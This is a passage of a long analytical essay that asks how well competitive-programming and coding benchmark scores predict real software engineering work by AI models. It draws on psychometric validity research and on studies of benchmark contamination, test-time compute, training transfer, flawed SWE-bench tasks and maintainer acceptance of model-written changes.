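| Reading unfamiliar code | Searching several hundred thousand lines | No |
| Design | Deciding where rounding belongs and how to treat old invoices | Partly: choosing an algorithm |
| Implementation | Changing the calculation | Yes, in a short program |
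| Testing | Writing tests where none exist | Partly: trying out one's own program |
| Review | Answering a colleague's objection about a partner's import tool | No |
| Maintenance | Leaving code that someone else can change in two years | No |
| Recovery from mistakes | Noticing a bad fix and repairing the damage | Partly: debugging after a failed submission |

The verdicts in the last column are judgement calls, but even if a reader upgraded one or two of them, a contest problem would exercise only about half of the activities, even partly. A repository-level task adds reading unfamiliar code and some maintenance, but someone has usually already written down the requirements.

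### Speed and a stock of algorithms

Contests also reward things that most software jobs rarely need, which is Messick's second threat to validity. One is speed, which the ICPC uses to rank teams that solve the same number of problems. At work, taking an extra hour to find the right method hardly makes an engineer worse at the job, and taking time to check whether the request makes sense may make them better at it.

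Time limits don't put a model under stress as they do a person, but its developers can have it make many attempts at once. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, extra attempts alone raised o4-mini-medium's Codeforces rating by 541 points. Two models' contest scores may therefore differ because one developer paid for more computing. Whether that difference matters for real work depends on whether customers will pay for as much computing.

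Contests also reward knowing many algorithms. A contestant who has seen the fast Fourier transform used for matching strings will recognise the AtCoder puzzle about zeros and ones, while an equally good programmer who hasn't may spend the whole contest on it. At work, that programmer could look the method up or use a library that contains it. Algorithmic knowledge would not have helped with the invoices, but it matters more to people who build databases or trading systems, and Messick would not call it irrelevant for those jobs.

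### The gap in other benchmarks

AI developers no longer rely only on contest problems. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, October 2026) examined nine coding benchmarks from the reports on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. None consists of contest problems. Most set tasks in existing software projects, and one has agents build whole web applications.

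Berndt and colleagues looked for a statement of what each of nine benchmarks measures. They set one aside because its introductory post had too little detail. Of the other eight, only DeepSWE and SWE-bench Multilingual came with an explicit statement. For the remaining six, one researcher, with help from a language model, inferred a label such as "software development capability" from the task descriptions.

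Seven of the eight benchmarks report a pass rate, the share of tasks on which the agent's solution meets the acceptance criteria. Berndt and colleagues object that good results on such tasks are evidence of skill at implementation but do not necessarily show that an agent can understand requirements, design a system, or review and maintain code. They did not check what validation the benchmark makers had done, and they stress that they found possible threats to validity, not proof that any benchmark is invalid.

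Some of these benchmarks cover much more of the table than a contest does. SWE-Atlas, for example, has 124 tasks on answering questions about an existing program, 90 on writing tests and 70 on refactoring, and some are deliberately underspecified. FrontierCode also grades whether a change stays within its scope and follows the project's conventions, because code can pass every test and still be unacceptable to the project's maintainers. A single pass rate doesn't show which of these kinds of work an agent does well. Two agents can both score 60% on SWE-Atlas even though one is better at explaining programs and the other at changing them.

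Coding benchmarks in general mostly leave out the same activities as contest tasks do. Wang and colleagues sorted 178 coding benchmarks by phase of development and found that about 61% concerned implementation, 5% requirements and 3% design. In eight of the nine requirements benchmarks they list, the model answers once and cannot ask questions. Only one of the nine accounts for changing requirements at all, and it relies on people to score the results.

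*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) found similar weaknesses well beyond coding. Its 29 reviewers examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Although 78.2% defined what they measured, nearly half of those definitions concerned a concept whose meaning experts dispute. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Just over half (53.4%) came with some evidence of validity, and only 16.0% used statistical tests or gave the uncertainty of their results. The reviewers' judgements are approximate, because agreement was only moderate on 46 papers that two people read (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect).

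Bean and colleagues also show that a borrowed test can be too narrow in ways that are easy to miss. The AIME, an American school mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score is therefore weak evidence of how well it handles large numbers. Contest programming problems are also borrowed. Their writers wanted to rank contestants in an afternoon, so they sensibly left out unclear requests and old code.

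### When an omission does no harm

Contest scores could still predict real-world capability despite these omissions if skill in the missing activities rises along with contest skill. The Programmer Aptitude Test omitted every activity in the table, yet scores on tests like it correlated at about 0.33 with ratings of programmers' work.

A simple model shows when the reply succeeds. Suppose that one fifth of job performance comes from contest skill and four fifths from the missing skills, both scaled to a standard deviation of 1. If the two correlate at ρ, contest skill correlates with performance at

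(0.2 + 0.8ρ) / √(0.68 + 0.32ρ).

If the tested and untested skills are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), the test's correlation with job performance is only 0.24. It rises to 0.50 at ρ = 0.3, 0.73 at ρ = 0.6 and 0.94 at ρ = 0.9. A test that leaves out most of the job can therefore predict job performance very well if the skills are correlated strongly enough.

That proviso needs its own evidence. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, argue that a score supports a broader conclusion only with further assumptions, each of which needs justification. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, add that the evidence must be stronger the further the conclusion lies from what the test measured. Good results on olympiad mathematics are a reasonable basis for expecting a model to solve textbook linear algebra problems, but a poor one for calling it an expert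 human reasoner. Similarly, a high contest score is good evidence that a model can write a self-contained function to an exact specification, but much weaker evidence that it can handle the invoice complaint on its own.

The best support for the reply is that models' scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Models' rankings on tests of different abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, were often as similar as their rankings on two tests of the same ability. The researchers also took pairs of benchmarks and predicted whether each model would answer each question correctly, first using one ability score per model and then using a separate score for each benchmark. They measured accuracy by how often a correct answer had been given a higher predicted chance of being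 correct than a wrong answer. For pairs of one knowledge and one reasoning benchmark, separate scores raised this accuracy by only about one percentage point.

Desai and colleagues used only tasks that a model answers in one turn, so their results don't cover activities that contests leave out, such as asking a customer a question or working through a large program. They also did not control for general ability, which may have raised all the correlations. In an analysis of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared question format predicted similar model rankings better than a shared subject did. Contest problems and repository-level tasks usually share a format, since hidden tests grade the code in both, and this could make contest skill look more closely related to engineering skill than it is.

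*COMPASS* (Meaden, Jarosz and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on Python solutions to 50 problems from contests run by Codility, a company that sells coding tests to employers. It scored each program on correctness, speed with large inputs, and code quality, meaning how easy the program would be to understand and change, measured with a commercial code-analysis tool. Correctness correlated at 0.655 with speed but at only 0.089 with code quality. The most accurate model, o4-mini-high, had the lowest average quality.

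That result suggests that solving a contest problem and writing maintainable code are different skills, but it doesn't refute the reply. The correlation is across individual programs, while the reply is about differences between models, and three models are too few to test it. The quality scores were also close together, averaging between 89 and 93 out of 100. The correlation was 0.359 for Claude Opus 4, whose correctness varied most, so narrow ranges of scores may have hidden part of the relation in the other two models.

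Even a close correlation would not establish how well an agent performs real jobs. The simple model adds skills together, so strength in one makes up for weakness in another, but in many jobs a failure at one stage can ruin the result. Suppose that a job has eight stages, one for each activity in the table, that an agent gets each right 95% of the time, and that any failure ruins the result. If failures are independent, the agent finishes 66% of jobs. If it understands what is wanted only 40% of the time and the other stages stay at 95%, it finishes 28%. Perfect implementation would then raise the figure to just 29%, while understanding the request half the time would raise it to 35%. Real work is more forgiving because reviewers catch errors and engineers ask again, but an agent working alone has to catch its own errors.

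To settle this, researchers would have to take finished models released around the same time and score them on contest problems, on each activity that contests leave out, and on whole jobs. The reply would hold if contest scores alone predicted success on whole jobs about as well as all the scores together. It would fail if models with equal contest scores differed widely in, for example, finding out what a customer wants, and those differences predicted which models finished the job. Such a study is difficult at present because there are few benchmarks for requirements and design.

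Contest skill is weaker evidence of other software skills in models than in people, whose skills go together because of how they grow up and learn. Developers can automatically grade millions of attempts at contest problems, but they have no comparable way to grade whether a model asked the finance department the right question. If they train a model mainly on what they can grade, its contest skill can improve while its other skills don't.

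## Training for contests and what carries over

Schools and employers faced the problem of training aimed at a test long before AI developers did, because people prepare for tests that matter to them.

### How coaching weakens a test

People who take a mental ability test a second time usually score higher, though their ability has hardly changed. In 2007, John Hausknecht and colleagues combined 50 studies of such retests and found an average gain of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The gain was larger when people were coached between tests or got the same questions again.

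In 1991, Daniel Koretz and colleagues described an American school district that had replaced its standard test with a similar one. Third-graders' average mathematics score dropped by about half a school year, then returned to its old level within four years. When the researchers gave the old test to some of the later pupils, those pupils scored about half a school year lower than earlier pupils had. Teachers had evidently prepared each group for whichever test counted. The pupils did learn some mathematics, but less of it carried over to a similar test than their scores suggested.

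Coaching can make a test's predictions worse in two ways. Suppose a test correlates at 0.50 with job performance, and half the candidates take a course that raises their scores by two standard deviations without making them better at the job. If the coached candidates are otherwise like the rest, the variance of the scores doubles and the correlation falls to 0.50/√2, or 0.35. If everyone takes the course, the correlation stays at 0.50, but an employer who still uses the old scores to interpret results will overestimate job performance by one standard deviation on average.

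### Problems seen in training

AI models are often trained by accident on the contest problems later used to test them, because old problems and their solutions are all over the web. Researchers call this contamination. A model that has memorised the answers to a fifth of the problems and can solve half of the others will score 60% instead of 50%.

Developers try to filter out such problems. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, a report on training small NVIDIA models, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) removed training examples that shared a run of nine words with a test problem, and also tested on problems published after their training data ended. Matching exact words can miss reworded problems. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, El-Kishky, Wei and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, to look for test problems in the training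 data. Deng and Da (2025) kept some problems private in *SWE-Bench Pro*, a benchmark of long repository-level tasks.

A live contest is even safer because its problems are new to everyone. But it only rules out memorised answers, and a model may still have trained on thousands of similar problems.

### How NVIDIA trained for the olympiad

The NVIDIA system that outscored the top human at the 2026 informatics olympiad is a well-documented case of training for contests. Ginsburg's team collected 22,000 problems from online platforms and two decades of competitions. They used an automated process to package each problem with its tests and known solutions, and discarded problems that gave inconsistent verdicts.

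The next step was fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, another company's model, wrote 1.2 million worked solutions to train a small NVIDIA model with 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and 477,642 to train a large one with 550 billion. In some examples it improved an earlier solution, so that the NVIDIA models would learn to do the same.

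The team then trained the small model with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training makes the more successful approaches more likely. The model made 16 attempts at each problem and got a reward of 1 for a program that earned full credit and 0 for anything else. It learns nothing from a problem if all 16 attempts fail or all succeed. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, all 16 attempts fail in 44% of cases. The team skipped this step for the large model because it would have needed too much computing power.

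The last part, GenCorrect, involves no training. In each of five rounds, the model writes up to 200 programs for a problem. A script removes those that don't compile, sorts the rest into ten groups of similar programs and submits one from each group. The olympiad's grader returns points for each subtask, and in the next round the model receives these points along with some of the best programs so far. The five rounds use all 50 submissions that the olympiad allows per problem.

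The table shows the small model's scores on the 2025 olympiad, where a gold medal required 438.3 of 600 points. The first three rows show average scores for a single attempt.

| Stage | Points | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Before contest training | 130 | |
| After fine-tuning | 280 | 150 |
| After reinforcement learning | 291 | 11 |
| With GenCorrect | 468 | 177 |

Just over half of the total gain came from writing many programs and using the grader's feedback, without any change to the model. Training also helped. On a single attempt, the trained small model scored 291 points, while NVIDIA's ordinary 550-billion-parameter model scored 273. The small model had much more contest training, so comparing the two by their olympiad scores would partly reflect that difference in preparation.

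### More attempts instead of better ones

For the 2026 olympiad, Ginsburg's team used the large model, with a stronger model as its teacher, and raised the number of programs in the final round to 1,000 per problem. The model also wrote test inputs and a scoring script to help choose the last ten submissions. The system scored 535.4 points, compared with 498.27 for the best human and the 361.12 needed for a gold medal. It had the same time and submission limits as the contestants and no internet access, but it used up to 760 graphics processors. The olympiad did not supervise the run.

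Contamination can't explain the result, because the system competed before the problems became public. Luck played at most a small part. In five later runs with the standard version of GenCorrect, the model averaged 521.72 points. Its lowest score was 495.0, slightly below the top human's.

To fit in more attempts, the team stored the model's parameters less precisely. This cut its single-attempt score on the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8% but let it write 3.7 times as fast. The extra speed is worth the lower score when a grader checks everything within seconds, but it wouldn't be for the invoice complaint, because a person would have to review every attempt.

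OpenAI's entry at the 2024 olympiad, o1-ioi, shows how much the same model's score can depend on which of its programs are submitted. It wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask. According to El-Kishky and colleagues, submitting 50 of them at random would have earned 156 points on average, while the system earned 213 with its own selection method. With 10,000 submissions allowed per problem, it would have earned 362, enough for gold.

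In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reached gold on the 2025 problems by using a similar method with gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download. Its score rose steadily as they used more computing power.

Choosing among many attempts can also help with real software, if tests can be used to separate good changes from bad ones. Wang and colleagues had a 14-billion-parameter model write many fixes for each bug in SWE-bench Verified. They ran the project's own tests and tests the model had written to reproduce the bug, then chose the most common fix among those that did best. The share of bugs fixed rose from 43.1% to 53.8%. The amount of a contest system's advantage that carries over therefore depends partly on how well the work can be tested.

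### Contest specialists on other work

Ginsburg's team tested the specialised models only on contests and warns that the findings may not hold outside competitive programming. The training did carry over from one contest to another, but the contests involve much the same kind of task. The small model's success rate rose from 16.9% to 51.0% on the 2025 university finals and from 17.6% to 71.6% on LiveCodeBench Pro.

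Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, tested a related NVIDIA model on both kinds of work. They started from the same base model as the small model above, Nemotron-3-Nano, and their model reached gold level on the 2025 olympiad. They compared it with Nemotron-3-Nano and with Qwen3.5, a model of similar size from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Model | LiveCodeBench | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
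|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 68.3% | 38.8% | 8.5% |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | 87.2% | 50.2% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3.5 | 74.6% | 69.2% | 40.5% |

The gold-medal model scores far higher than Qwen3.5 on contest problems but far lower on both agent benchmarks, so someone choosing an agent by contest scores would have picked the wrong one. The two models started from different base models, so this comparison doesn't show that contest training is useless for agents. The gold-medal model improved on Nemotron-3-Nano's scores on all three benchmarks. But Yang and colleagues had also trained it on hundreds of thousands of examples of repairing software and using a command line, which probably explains much of its improvement on the agent benchmarks.

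### One kind of training at a time

OpenAI's 2025 paper on contest programming is an early argument that contest skill carries over. In it, El-Kishky and colleagues concluded that better reasoning helps with real software as well as contests. Each new model they compared had a higher Codeforces rating than the last: 808 for GPT-4o, 1258 for o1-preview, 1673 for o1 and 2724 for o3. Scores on SWE-bench Verified also rose at each step, by 8.1, 8.6 and 22.8 percentage points.

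The evidence supports that conclusion, but we can learn little from it about the effect of contest training. OpenAI had trained o1 and o3 to reason in general, which could have raised both scores. The model with extra contest training was o1-ioi, and the paper reports no software engineering result for it.

Wang and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of contest training. They trained three models (two with 8 billion parameters and one with 14 billion) in five stages of reinforcement learning and tested them after each stage. The table shows the average change across the three models, in percentage points.

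| Training stage | LiveCodeBench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | +10.1 | +3.2 |
| Following exact instructions | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Mathematics | +0.9 | +1.2 |
| Contest problems | +3.1 | +0.6 |
| Repairing software | −0.1 | +4.8 |

Training on contest problems improved the models' bug-fixing scores by only 0.6 points on 500 bugs, which could easily be chance. Training on repairs did not improve their contest results. The largest gain on contest problems came from the first stage of training, which rewarded answers that people would prefer. Wang and colleagues think this stage helped because the models stopped rambling and repeating themselves, which left more room for reasoning.

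Contest training may still transfer to some extent. If its gains on repairs had been as large relative to its gains on contests as they were for the preference stage, SWE-bench scores would have risen by about one point, which is hard to distinguish from 0.6. The models were also small and did not work as agents. They followed a fixed procedure of finding the relevant files, writing a fix and checking it, so the experiment could not detect better planning or tool use.

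Researchers could run a stronger test by comparing NVIDIA's small olympiad model with the original Nemotron-3-Nano on the same repository-level tasks. The olympiad model gained 54 points on LiveCodeBench Pro, so even modest transfer should be visible. Researchers would have to check that it can still use an agent's tools, because narrow training can damage that ability without affecting a model's other programming skills.

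### Training on bug fixes

Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, studied transfer in the opposite direction. Most of them work at the programming-tools company JetBrains. They took seven public models that other groups had trained on records of agents fixing bugs and compared each with the model it started from. This training had raised SWE-bench Verified scores by 13 to 33 points.

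The researchers then tested the models on LiveCodeBench and on three tasks from Django, a toolkit for building websites. In the Django tasks, a model writes a missing piece of code from a description, completes a half-written piece, or repairs a broken one. Scores fell in 18 of the 28 comparisons, including five of the seven on LiveCodeBench, and rose in the other ten. They fell this often even though 46% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified come from Django, which should have given the trained models an advantage.

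Shibaev and colleagues also trained two models on each Django task separately. Each of the six resulting models improved on the task it was trained on, but in 18 comparisons on other tasks, 13 scores fell and five rose. The researchers conclude that developers shouldn't present a gain on one targeted benchmark as a gain in general coding ability.

Some of the losses had little to do with programming. One small model's success rate at writing missing code fell from 52.9% to 5.9%, largely because it wrapped its answers in the format of an agent's commands, which the grader couldn't read. Without the two models that had trouble following instructions, 11 scores fell and nine rose, which looks like no transfer rather than harm. The models were old and fairly weak by late 2026 standards, and each comparison rests on a single run.

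The models answered the test directly instead of working as agents, so the test left out much of what the training had taught. When the researchers gave a larger trained model an agent's tools and ten steps to write the missing code, it succeeded 39.6% of the time, compared with 8.6% for the same model before training. So the training had taught it to work as an agent, which is part of autonomous software work. But even with 75 steps, the trained model reached only 63.5%, about the same as the original model answering directly.

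### Habits that carry over

Training on more varied work has given better results. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,000 changes to existing software and 700 command-line jobs. The model earned partial credit for each requirement it met, but nothing if it broke a working feature. Its scores rose by 4.7 to 20.0 points on all six outside benchmarks, including from 67.4% to 82.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. It also succeeded on five out of 20 builds that can take an agent hours, up from one before training, although the training included nothing that long.

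The researchers read records of both versions working on the same tasks to see what had changed. On one task with 20 requirements, the original model built nearly everything but put two functions in the wrong place and failed 16 of 137 tests. The trained model checked every requirement and passed all the tests. On other tasks, the trained model was more careful to keep existing features working, and it built its own way to check a result when the task provided none. Mehta and colleagues think it had learned to finish jobs, since the original model already had most of the necessary knowledge.

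The researchers work for Surge AI, which made the training tasks, so they had some reason to look for good news. They ran each benchmark only once, and their examples of better habits come from tasks that only the trained model solved. The overall gain is still too large to be chance. *CodeMidas* (2026) found a similar pattern with training tasks built from existing source code. The success rate on DeepSWE, a benchmark that asks for new features in existing projects, rose from 10.0% to 21.7%, and scores on four other outside benchmarks also improved.

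Mehta and colleagues had earlier trained a model on office work, with no software tasks, and its SWE-Bench Pro score rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. Office work is less related to programming than contests are, but like a software job it involves many steps, several tools and a list of requirements.

Psychologists have long had an explanation for such results. In 1901, Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had people practise estimating the areas of rectangles, and found that they improved less at estimating other shapes and sizes. They argued that practice at one task helps with another only as far as the two have elements in common. Contests and software jobs do share some elements. For example, o3 often wrote a slow but simple program to check the answers of its fast one, and an engineer could do the same. But contests give a model no practice at some parts of the job, such as keeping old features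 working.

### When a contest gain means more

A higher contest score is good evidence of wider ability when it results from training that was not aimed at contests. The progress from GPT-4o to o3 is probably an example, as is the preference stage in NVIDIA's experiment, which raised both contest and repair scores.

Contest scores are much weaker evidence of real-world software ability when the developer has trained the model on contest problems, even if the test problems are new. The 2026 olympiad result shows skill at solving unfamiliar contest problems, but the only experiment that isolates contest training found little or no benefit for repairing software. A gain from extra attempts is evidence of wider ability only for jobs where the attempts can be checked as reliably as in a contest.

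Someone who sees only the new score can't tell these cases apart. The developer would have to publish single-attempt results and describe what the model trained on. The most useful addition would be scores from before and after the contest gain on work the developer did not train the model to do. If those scores are the same, the higher contest score is no reason to expect the model to do better on a whole software job.

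## How real-world success is measured

To find out whether gains on contest-style tasks carry over to real software work, researchers need a measure of success at that work, and good measures are rare. Researchers who study hiring call this the criterion problem. In *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance*, Gottfredson (1991) describes how psychologists developed their tests far more carefully than the measures of job performance they used to check them. Critics accused them of using whichever measure was easiest to get.

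### Deficient and contaminated criteria

In his 1949 textbook, Robert Thorndike called the complete goal of hiring someone the "ultimate criterion". Nobody can measure everything an engineer contributes to a company, so researchers use a stand-in. The National Research Council's *Evaluating the Quality of Performance Measures* (1991) describes two ways a stand-in can mislead: it can leave out important parts of the job (criterion deficiency), or things outside the job can affect it (criterion contamination). These are Messick's two threats to a test, applied to the measure of the outcome. Judging engineers by how many lines of code they write has both problems, because the count doesn't reflect whether the code works and is higher for engineers with a wordy style.

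The US military's enlistment test is a real example. The armed services used to check it against recruits' training grades, which were reliable and easy to obtain. But those grades came mostly from written tests, so the services had shown only that one written test predicted others. The grades were weak evidence of how well recruits handled equipment. Good readers also probably had an advantage on both the enlistment test and the training tests that they would not have had on the job. The National Research Council warns that contamination is most serious when the irrelevant factor, here reading skill, also affects the predictor, because the test then looks better at predicting job performance than it is. In the 1980s, the services began a large project to measure job performance directly, with hands-on tasks such as the radio repair described earlier.

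### How noise hides a correlation

Even a measure of the right thing can be unreliable. Two supervisors who know the same employee often disagree about their performance. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than measurement error. In a 1996 meta-analysis, Chockalingam Viswesvaran, Deniz Ones and Frank Schmidt estimated the reliability of one supervisor's rating of overall performance at 0.52, so almost half of the variance was measurement error.

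If the noise has nothing to do with the test, ratings still rise with test scores as they did before, but they scatter more widely, and this lowers the correlation. Psychologists call the effect attenuation:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of test × reliability of criterion).

With a perfectly reliable test and a rating reliability of 0.52, a true correlation of 0.50 appears as 0.50 × √0.52 = 0.36.

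Results for Marine Corps riflemen show how much this can matter. The National Research Council lists how reliably the marines performed each task when they repeated it, and how strongly their scores on the task correlated with an aptitude score. The last column is that correlation divided by the square root of the task's reliability.

| Task | Reliability | Correlation with aptitude | Corrected correlation |
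|---|---|---|---|
| Land navigation | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| First aid | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| Squad automatic weapon | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Live rifle fire | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

Before the correction, aptitude appears to matter much more for navigation than for first aid. The correction removes most of that difference, but shooting still has only a weak link with aptitude.

The table corrects for noise in the criterion but not in the aptitude test. This is the right choice for an employer, who cares about real job performance but has to select people with a noisy test.

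The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of reliability. Ozkum's *Do selection tests "really" work better than we think they do?* cites a study of ratings from several kinds of colleagues, in which only 30% of the variance came from the person being rated. Another 30% came from the raters, some of whom are more generous than others. At a reliability of 0.30, a true correlation of 0.50 would appear as 0.27.

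Foster and colleagues had used a similar figure, 25%, to argue that hiring tests work better than people think. Eight common tests together explained 16.4% of the variance in ratings, which is 66% of the 25% that concerns the person rated. Ozkum objects that this holds only if the tests predict none of the other 75%. If charming people do well in interviews and also get kinder ratings from some supervisors, interviews predict ratings partly because of the supervisors' bias.

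Noise does the least harm when an employer only wants to choose between tests. It lowers every test's correlation by the same proportion, so, as Gottfredson points out, the best test still looks best if the study covers enough people. NVIDIA's study covered ten models, which was too few to ensure this. Contamination and deficiency can make the wrong test look best no matter how many people or models a study includes.

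For AI models, the reliability of benchmark scores depends on how much the models differ. Suppose chance variation in each model's score has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, the reliability is 144/(144 + 2.25), or 0.98. If researchers compare only the leading models, whose true scores have a standard deviation of about 2 points, reliability falls to 4/(4 + 2.25), or 0.64.

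Some benchmarks are noisier than that. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) reran the reference solutions from three benchmarks in which agents make existing programs faster. They used four types of machine. Only 11 of 140 solutions on SWE-Perf met the benchmark makers' standard for a valid task every time, compared with 39 of 102 on GSO and 411 of 498 on SWE-fficiency.

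Eight agents appeared on both of the last two leaderboards, and 9 of the 28 possible pairs were ranked in opposite orders. This is partly because the benchmarks have different scoring rules. SWE-fficiency penalises slow programs so heavily that an agent's ten worst tasks accounted for between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight in its score. A contest score that perfectly predicted one leaderboard would therefore be a mediocre predictor of the other, even though both benchmarks test the same kind of work.

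### Best effort and ordinary work

In 1988, Paul Sackett, Sheldon Zedeck and Lawrence Fogli compared two measures of supermarket cashiers' speed. The shops' scanners recorded each cashier's speed on ordinary days. The researchers also had the cashiers check out standard trolleys of groceries as quickly and accurately as they could. The two measures correlated only weakly, at roughly 0.1 to 0.3.

Psychologists distinguish between typical and maximum performance. People show their maximum performance when they know someone is testing them, agree to try as hard as they can, and need to sustain the effort only briefly. A programming contest meets all three conditions. Typical performance also depends on how hard someone works when nobody is watching.

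A model's maximum performance is the best of many attempts at the highest effort setting, and its typical performance is one run at the settings a customer would normally pay for. The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose agent A always completes the same 40 of 100 jobs and never the other 60, while agent B has a 20% chance of completing any job on each attempt. In a single run, A completes 40 jobs and B about 20. If the best of ten attempts at each job counts, A still completes 40 but B completes about 89.

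Chen and colleagues report that on 85.3% of 450 tasks, at least one of ten agents made the program at least as fast as the reference solution did. A company could match that rate by running all ten and always picking the best result, but the figure is little help in predicting how any one agent will perform in an ordinary run.

Published scores are often closer to a model's maximum performance than to its typical one. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, for example, compares models at their highest available effort unless it notes otherwise. Such scores help readers judge what a model could do for someone with a large budget, but an employer deciding which everyday work to give it also needs results from ordinary settings.

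### Passing a project's tests

Most of the studies in earlier sections measured real-world success with SWE-bench Verified. Its tasks are bugs that people have already fixed in 12 Python projects. Hidden tests check each new fix. Some of these tests failed before the original fix, and others should pass both before and after it. OpenAI made the benchmark in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 tasks from an older collection and keeping 500.

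OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether this was due to the models or the problems. It selected 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5%, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. For instance, one set of tests required a function named get_annotation, a name that the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

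About 82 problems in SWE-bench Verified, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. If nobody could solve them, a perfect engineer would score only 84%. Epoch AI had estimated that 5% to 10% were flawed, but its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

Models can still pass some of these problems by remembering the answer, because the original fixes are public. OpenAI tested models from three companies, and all of them could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called edit_only that was not in the description. The model's reasoning included the fact that the project had added such a parameter around that version. Hiring researchers call this kind of problem criterion contamination, since remembering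 an old fix doesn't help an engineer with a new bug.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then withdrew the recommendation later in the year. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken too. The top score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so lax that an incomplete solution passes. This was the fault reviewers cited most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. To pass the other broken tasks, a model has to guess what the tests check for or remember it.

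### What maintainers would accept

A software project's maintainers decide whether to merge a change into the shared code. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models' abilities, has twice compared maintainers' standards with those of automatic tests.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff examined 15 of its changes by hand and judged none of them ready to merge. Eleven of the 15 had failed the tests, so only four passed the tests but were not ready to merge. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each one, about a third of the time the original tasks had taken.

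Four cases are too few to estimate how often maintainers would accept a change that passes the tests. Even if they would accept half of such changes, METR would have found no acceptable ones in a sample of four about 6% of the time. The two projects also have unusually strict standards.

The second, much larger study, METR (2026), found that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the model-written changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 changes by five models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of these.

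This 68% is a measure of how unreliable the criterion is, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, which raised 34% to 50%. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rate with maintainers was 24 percentage points lower than their pass rate on the automatic tests. Maintainers rejected some changes for bad style, but other changes failed to fix the bug or broke other parts of the program.

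The size of the gap is less certain than METR's error bars show, because METR calculated them as if the 68% were exact. With only 47 changes, the true figure could be between about 55% and 81%, so the model that got 50% after the adjustment could have scored between 42% and 62%. Each model also had just one attempt and couldn't respond to reviewers' comments the way a human contributor would. METR therefore doesn't treat the gap as a lasting limit on what models can do. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old.

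METR also found that models improved 9.6 points a year more slowly by the maintainers' standard than on the benchmark. The difference shrank to 4.1 points, which could easily be due to chance, when METR counted only models that were the best available at their release. If the difference were real, progress on the benchmark would increasingly overstate progress at the job.

Cognition's benchmark *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) uses tasks and grading criteria that more than 20 open-source developers wrote for projects they maintain. They spent over 40 hours on each task. The requests are informal, and the agent has to work out the rest from the existing code. For example, if a request mentions a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a similar place nearby, the agent should fix both. A change that fails any essential criterion gets zero, and other changes earn points for each criterion they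 meet.

Scores can be much lower under the stricter standard. The Decoder reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro but 29.3% on an earlier version of FrontierCode. On version 2.0, the best score in Anthropic's comparison is 49.1%, for Claude Fable 5.2. A change can meet every essential criterion and still lose points, so this score is not the share of changes that maintainers would merge, and the share that meets every essential criterion is probably higher.

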